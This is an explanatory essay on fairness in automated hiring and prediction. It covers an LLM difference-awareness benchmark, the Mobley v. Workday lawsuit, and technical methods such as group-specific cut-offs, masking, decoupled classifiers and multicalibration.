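An audit that swaps names counts any change in the answer as bias. An employer who hired finance graduates from the majority and engineers from the minority would fail such an audit, even though that rule was the best one for the steered students. In 2025 Wang and colleagues published a test of difference awareness, the ability of a model to recognise when it should treat groups differently. A simple case is a question about the male-only US military draft.

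The part of the test that concerns value judgments has four sets of questions, on stereotypes, offensive language, underrepresentation in occupations and cultural appropriation. Each set has 1,000 questions where the right answer singles out one group and 1,000 where it treats both alike. Two scores summarise the results:

DiffAware = correct group chosen / all questions that call for a difference

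CtxtAware = correct group chosen / (correct group chosen + groups wrongly singled out when equal treatment was right)

DiffAware resembles a true positive rate, and CtxtAware resembles a positive predictive value. A model that chose the correct group in every question that had one, but also singled out a group in all the questions that didn't, would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

Models have done poorly on this test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models often can recognize when group membership should matter but default to the simpler rule of treating everyone the same, whereas many researchers had concluded that models lack this ability. They asked ten models to decide first whether group membership should matter and then choose an answer. This two-step method got the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations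 of model and question set. In nearly every combination, it beat asking directly, asking the model to review its answer for bias, and giving it definitions of the two principles. The main competing method was showing the model worked examples from the same question set.

They also looked inside some of the models for units whose activity changed with the principle applied. Switching off the units linked to treating groups differently lowered the DiffAware score by 17% on average. Switching off the units linked to equal treatment lowered the share of correct equal-treatment answers by 35%. Switching off the same number of random units did much less damage.

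I find the case for a shortcut plausible but incomplete. In the first step, the model is asked directly whether a difference matters, which may push it towards finding one, and DiffAware doesn't penalise differences in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's first answer didn't always improve its second, so part of the difficulty is deciding what should follow from a difference.

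The answers are open to dispute. One question asks whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black or White Americans among college teachers, and the listed answer is Black Americans. Many people would disagree, and an employer who favoured individual applicants on that basis could face a disparate treatment claim. The four sets also don't test whether a model can recognise that the same credential predicts different performance in two groups, which a screener of the steered students would need to do.

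### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over screening software concerns Workday, whose customers include many of the largest US companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and every employer rejected him, in some cases within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, which his lawyers say could have revealed his race.

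He and three other plaintiffs allege that the software disproportionately harms Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also allege that Workday trains it on employers' existing workforces, which would repeat the problem with Amazon's tool. Workday denies both claims. The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of employers because employers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

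On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest version of the case against Workday. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California law even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* quotes the alleged proxies, including "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". The plaintiff making this claim has asthma and has survived cancer, according to HR Dive. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. At this stage a judge asks only whether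 the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling is not evidence that the software uses these proxies.

The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Little is public about how any of them treats different groups. Workday tests its products for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge let it withhold the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data was privileged because lawyers had selected it in order to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants.

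In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence the features scored most of these people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age or give an opinion on causation, and that applicants describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that didn't.

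That last comparison is weak evidence either way. According to the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or fewer than eight per 100 applications. Most applicants would therefore report rejection or silence whether a feature had halved their chances or had no effect.

Mobley's own record is weak evidence for a similar reason. Someone with a 2% chance at each job, independent of the others, would have a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. To show a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how often the features advanced equally qualified applicants from different groups, and no such comparison is public. On 9 March 2027, Lin will hear arguments on whether the case can proceed for whole groups of applicants.

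## Training one model for all groups or one for each

When a feature means different things in two groups, a developer can leave group membership out of the model, use it only during training, or fit a separate model for each group. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of disparity that these choices affect. A model has treatment disparity if it formally treats members of different groups differently, and impact disparity if outcomes differ between the groups. The names resemble the legal terms disparate treatment and disparate impact, but a model can meet the technical standard and still break the law.

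### Equal rates from a model that can't see the group

Some methods try to avoid both treating groups differently and selecting them at different rates. They use the protected attribute during training to bring the selection rates together, but the trained model doesn't receive it as an input. If the attribute is sex, the model can select more women only by giving higher scores to people with features that women tend to have.

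Lipton and colleagues show the result with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Women averaged about five years of experience and men 11. Past hiring depended only on experience, with a fairly sharp cut-off near ten years. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. A published method of this kind made the hiring rates almost equal, but only by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whom experience alone would have ruled out.

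The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added artificial discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features barely predicted an applicant's sex (AUC 0.59). Even so, the method changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, including five women whose records resembled men's.

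Lipton and colleagues recommend a separate cut-off for each group instead. Suppose a firm hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of doing well. Hiring a woman with a 45% chance reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1 (0.55 − 0.45), while hiring one with a 30% chance reduces it by 0.4. The firm can therefore narrow a gap in hiring rates with the least loss of accuracy by accepting the women just below the cut-off and rejecting the men just above it. Lipton and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same selection rates is more accurate, provided the firm knows each person's true probability given their features and group.

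In the admissions data, the ratio of women's to men's admission rates was 71% without correction. The method that hides sex could raise it to 78% at most. Separate cut-offs for women and men raised it to about 100%, and their accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of hiding sex. They also keep candidates in the same order within each sex, and a firm can lower one group's cut-off without raising the other's.

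Separate cut-offs determine how many people a firm takes from each group, but the score still determines which ones. A group-blind score ranks the minority's finance graduates above its engineers wherever the cut-off is set, so the firm would still pick the wrong minority students. The proof avoids this problem by assuming a group-aware score, but the experiment with master's applicants used a group-blind one.

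If the other features reveal sex completely, a model that doesn't use sex openly can still infer it and apply separate cut-offs. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should be at least as legally suspect as one that uses sex openly. They also warn that these methods reward developers for adding features that predict sex but not performance. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that deploying such a model changes people's incentives and may amplify the injustice it was meant to reduce. For example, an employer that rewards long hair gives women a reason to conform to a stereotype.

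### Train, then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, use the attribute in training for a different purpose, which is to stop other features from standing in for it. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the most accurate model using all features, including the protected attribute.
2. When predicting, give the attribute the same value for everyone, for example by treating every applicant as a woman.
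3. Add a constant to all scores, chosen to make the decisions as accurate as possible on separate data.

The table compares three versions of a linear classifier. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Data | Accuracy: full / attribute omitted / masked | Gap: full / attribute omitted / masked |
|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, by sex | 82.5% / 82.4% / 82.3% | 17 / 16 / 9 points |
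| German credit risk, by age | 75% / 73% / 74% | 26 / 23 / 19 points |
| COMPAS reoffending, by race | 76.8% / 76.5% / 76.6% | 35 / 22 / 20 points |

Masking lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. On the income data the loss was 0.2 points, which is larger than it sounds because predicting a low income for everybody is already right 75.6% of the time.

Ghili and colleagues don't aim for equal rates, and give an example of why that can be the wrong target. In their example, a college discriminates against one group, but its members do so well on the SAT that the college still admits three quarters of them and only half of the other group. Equalising the rates would mean turning away even more of the group that already faces discrimination.

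The method's guarantee holds only if the features rank people the same way in both groups. If the groups differ only in level, the value used for masking doesn't matter, because the constant makes up for it. In the simplest cases, the result then matches the discrimination-free insurance price. If the groups differ in slope, the choice of value can determine the result. For example, if a sports car adds 40 to men's costs and nothing to women's, the surcharge is 40 when every driver is treated as a man and zero when every driver is treated as a woman. Similarly, an employer that treated all the steered students as members of the majority would go back to hiring only finance graduates.

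### A model for each group

Adding group membership as a feature doesn't help a linear model with the steered students either. The model can then raise or lower a whole group's scores, but it still gives finance the same weight in both groups. It must therefore get at least one of the four combinations of subject and group wrong.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, measure this problem by the "cost of coupling", the largest possible difference in average error between the best shared model and the best set of separate models of the same type. For linear classifiers, it is at least 25 percentage points. Suppose a yes/no feature perfectly predicts the outcome within each of two groups, but in opposite directions, and the four combinations of group and feature are equally common. The best shared linear model then errs on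 a quarter of people, while two separate models make no errors. Decision trees of limited size have the same problem, but a tree of unlimited size can split on group first and then contain a separate model for each group.

Separate models can still answer to a common goal. The procedure first trains several models for each group, each of which selects a different number of people. It then tries every combination of one model per group and keeps the one with the lowest joint loss, a formula in which the developer states how much accuracy to give up for fairness. One such formula, for two groups with error rates ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, is

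(1 − λ)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + λ|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|

The weight λ must not exceed one half, because a larger λ can reward making one group's predictions worse without helping the other. For example, if the two groups' error rates are 10% and 20% and λ = 0.75, the loss is 0.15. Raising the first group's error rate to 20% lowers the loss to 0.10. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who closes a gap between students by misteaching the stronger ones.

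The procedure was tested on 47 public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as the group. It reduced errors on many datasets and increased them on far fewer. But when each model learned only from its own group's records, a shared model did significantly better on a number of datasets. The experiment tests the method's accuracy, but because the groups were arbitrary, it can't show how often separate models would help women or racial minorities.

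### Pooling error and small samples

A shared model can be wrong about a small group because it learns mostly from other people, while a separate model can be wrong because it has too little data. Suppose a lender wants to estimate how often minority applicants with a certain credit history repay. The true rate is 60% for the minority and 70% for the majority, and the lender has data on 900 majority applicants. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of three estimates of the minority's rate, in percentage points.

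| Minority records | Minority records only | All records pooled | Best weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |

With 20 minority records, sampling error is larger than the error from pooling the groups. From about 25 records onwards, the minority's own data give the better estimate. If the true rates were 68% and 70%, pooling would cause less error, and the lender would need about 1,450 minority records before separate estimation was better. A full model estimates many such quantities at once, so it needs even more data.

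The mixture counts majority records at a reduced weight, and it does best at every size. But the ideal weight depends on how much the groups differ, which the lender doesn't know. Dwork and colleagues choose the weight by testing several values on records held out of training. They also derive a bound on the error, under which a group should ignore outside data once it has at least

(2/Δ²) · ln(2|C|/δ)

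records. Here |C| is the number of models under consideration, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and Δ limits how much the difference in error between any two models can vary from group to group. With 1,000 models, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 2,100 records. Doubling Δ cuts it to about 530.

### Guarantees that no group would rather switch

A developer can check whether separate models benefit everyone. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, borrowed from economics the idea that a fair division is one in which nobody would rather have another person's share. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, turn it into two conditions on accuracy. Let R_g(h) be the error rate of model h in group g, h_g the model assigned to that group, and h₀ a pooled model that ignores groups. Then for every group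 g and every other group k:

- Rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀), so no group would do better with the pooled model.
- Envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k), so no group would do better with another group's model.

In one example, the features predict opposite outcomes in two groups of almost equal size. Separate models have an error rate of 33% in each group. A single model trained on both groups fits the slightly larger one and has an error rate of 67% on the other. Requiring a single model to be equally accurate for both groups gives each an error rate of 50%, which is worse for both than separate models.

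The procedure starts with the pooled model and splits the data by one attribute at a time, such as sex and then age. It discards any set of models that significantly violates either condition on held-out data. Across five datasets, the main version produced no significant violations on the final test data, while fitting a separate logistic regression for every combination of attributes produced five. On data about sleep apnoea, the procedure used only two models for six groups and improved one group's accuracy by 31 percentage points.

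The tests treat a set of models as harmless until the data show otherwise, so they can easily miss harm to a small group. The conditions also assume that people want accurate predictions. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but a loan applicant who is likely to default would rather be predicted to repay. Ustun and colleagues recommend their approach for fields such as medicine and consider equality between groups a suitable standard for hiring and sentencing.

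### Groups harmed by their own data

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that some groups of patients get worse predictions when a model uses their age and sex. It compares two models that screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, one fitted with age and sex and one without.

| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
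| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The model adjusts the score by one amount for age and another for sex, so it can't represent a risk that depends on the combination. The harm in this table is small, about one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women. Tests on six clinical datasets give better evidence. In four of them, with the standard method, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate or would have done significantly better with another group's predictions.

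No single technique fixed this. On one heart dataset, giving each combination of age and sex its own adjustment removed the harm to older men but introduced harm to older women. In a shared model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with kidney injury, adding race and sex reduced the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised the error for Black men by 2.7 points. Compared with the shared model without race and sex, a separate model reduced the error for Black women by 33 points, while the shared model with both attributes reduced it by 3.5. For white men, the shared model with both attributes reduced the error by 8.1 points, more than the separate model's 3.7.

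Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever model works best for it. A clinic should choose the models on one set of records and check the choice on another, since the best of several models on a small sample may have scored best by chance.

### Multicalibration for overlapping groups

Training separate models becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 combinations, and each needs its own data. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead corrects one model until its scores are accurate for every group on a long list. The groups may overlap, so the same person can count as a woman, a young person and a young woman.

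For every group S on the list and every score v, the average outcome must be within a small tolerance α of the score:

|E[Y | f(X) = v, X ∈ S] − v| ≤ α

The definition exempts combinations of group and score that cover very few people. Suppose a model gives everyone a 50% risk in a population with equal numbers of younger and older women and men.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 30% | 70% | 50% |
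| Older | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score is right on average for women, men, younger people and older people, but it is off by 20 points for everyone. If the list of groups includes the four combinations of sex and age, the algorithm finds a group and score where the error is too large, changes those people's scores to their average outcome, and repeats. Correcting the scores of younger women lowers the average squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. Every correction lowers the average squared error by at least some minimum amount, and that error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

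This approach uses everyone's data and departs from the shared model only where a group's records justify it. It also gives a stronger guarantee than ordinary calibration. The bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone would not meet this guarantee if the list of groups included people with good credit histories in poor areas. But someone has to choose the list, and the model needs the attributes that define the groups. Like other group-aware models, it reproduces any bias in the label.

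### Differences in 400 census comparisons

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measured how often a feature is more useful for predicting one group's outcomes than another's, which they call differential predictability. They used 2018 US census survey data to predict the logarithm of full-time workers' incomes. Fifty states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex, and into white and non-white) and four features gave 400 comparisons. For each group, they calculated how much its own best linear model reduced the error of a baseline that predicts the average income for everyone. The ratio of the two reductions is

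r = [R₀(f₀) − R₀(f₀\*)] / [R₁(f₀) − R₁(f₁\*)]

where f₀ is the baseline, f₀\* and f₁\* are the best models for groups 0 and 1, and R₀ and R₁ are the errors in those groups. A ratio of 1 means that the feature offers both groups the same improvement. The ratios ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. Only 27% lay between 0.8 and 1.25, and 26% differed from 1 by more than a factor of two.

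| Feature | Median, men to women | Beyond a factor of two | Median, white to non-white | Beyond a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.32 | 2% of states | 0.61 | 34% of states |
| Education | 0.88 | 4% | 0.69 | 12% |
| Marital status | 1.62 | 14% | 0.53 | 50% |
| Being the head of household | 1.01 | 6% | 0.30 | 86% |

These ratios are not a direct measure of group-dependent meaning. With squared error and a shared baseline, the reduction in group g is

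slope² × variance of the feature in g + (average income in g − overall average)²

Suppose a feature has the same slope and variance in both groups, and the first term is 0.02 for each. If the majority's average log income is close to the overall average and the minority's is 0.2 lower, the reductions are about 0.02 for the majority and 0.06 for the minority, a ratio of about a third. Where most workers are white, the overall average is close to theirs, which may explain part of the large asymmetry by race. Using several features together brought some of the ratios closer to 1. In California, the ratio by race was 2.14 for age alone and 1.14 for all four features.

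When one model has to serve every group, a common rule is to minimise the largest shortfall between that model and the best model for any single group. In North Dakota, with age as the only feature, this rule achieved 82% of the possible improvement over the baseline for non-white workers but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline. Han and colleagues instead maximise the smallest share of the possible improvement that any group receives, which gave both groups 57%. Their rule guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, a weaker guarantee than rationality, which compares each group's model with a trained pooled model.

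### Law, missing labels and poor categories

The most accurate approach may be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs for them, because of race or sex. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions ban even giving features different weights for different groups in tasks such as hiring. Kleinberg and colleagues call the algorithm that learns from past data the "trainer" and the model it produces to score applicants the "screener". Train-then-mask gives protected attributes only to the trainer, whereas separate models and separate cut-offs also need them when scoring applicants. Masking therefore carries less risk of a disparate treatment claim, but it can't handle a feature that predicts better outcomes in one group and worse outcomes in another.

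Group labels may also be missing. Lenders often can't ask for them, and patients who expect worse predictions have a reason to withhold them or give false ones. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proposes a method that divides people into groups without demographic data and trains a model for each, so that every group prefers its own model. The groups it finds may not match race or sex, so this guarantee may not hold for women or for a racial minority.

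Even complete labels can describe people badly. In the kidney study, men whose race was recorded as "other" would have had an error rate 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any other race. A catch-all category like this one, or like "non-white" in the census study, can combine people with little in common. Finer categories would fit people better but leave fewer records in each, and Dwork and colleagues concede that it isn't clear how far to subdivide.
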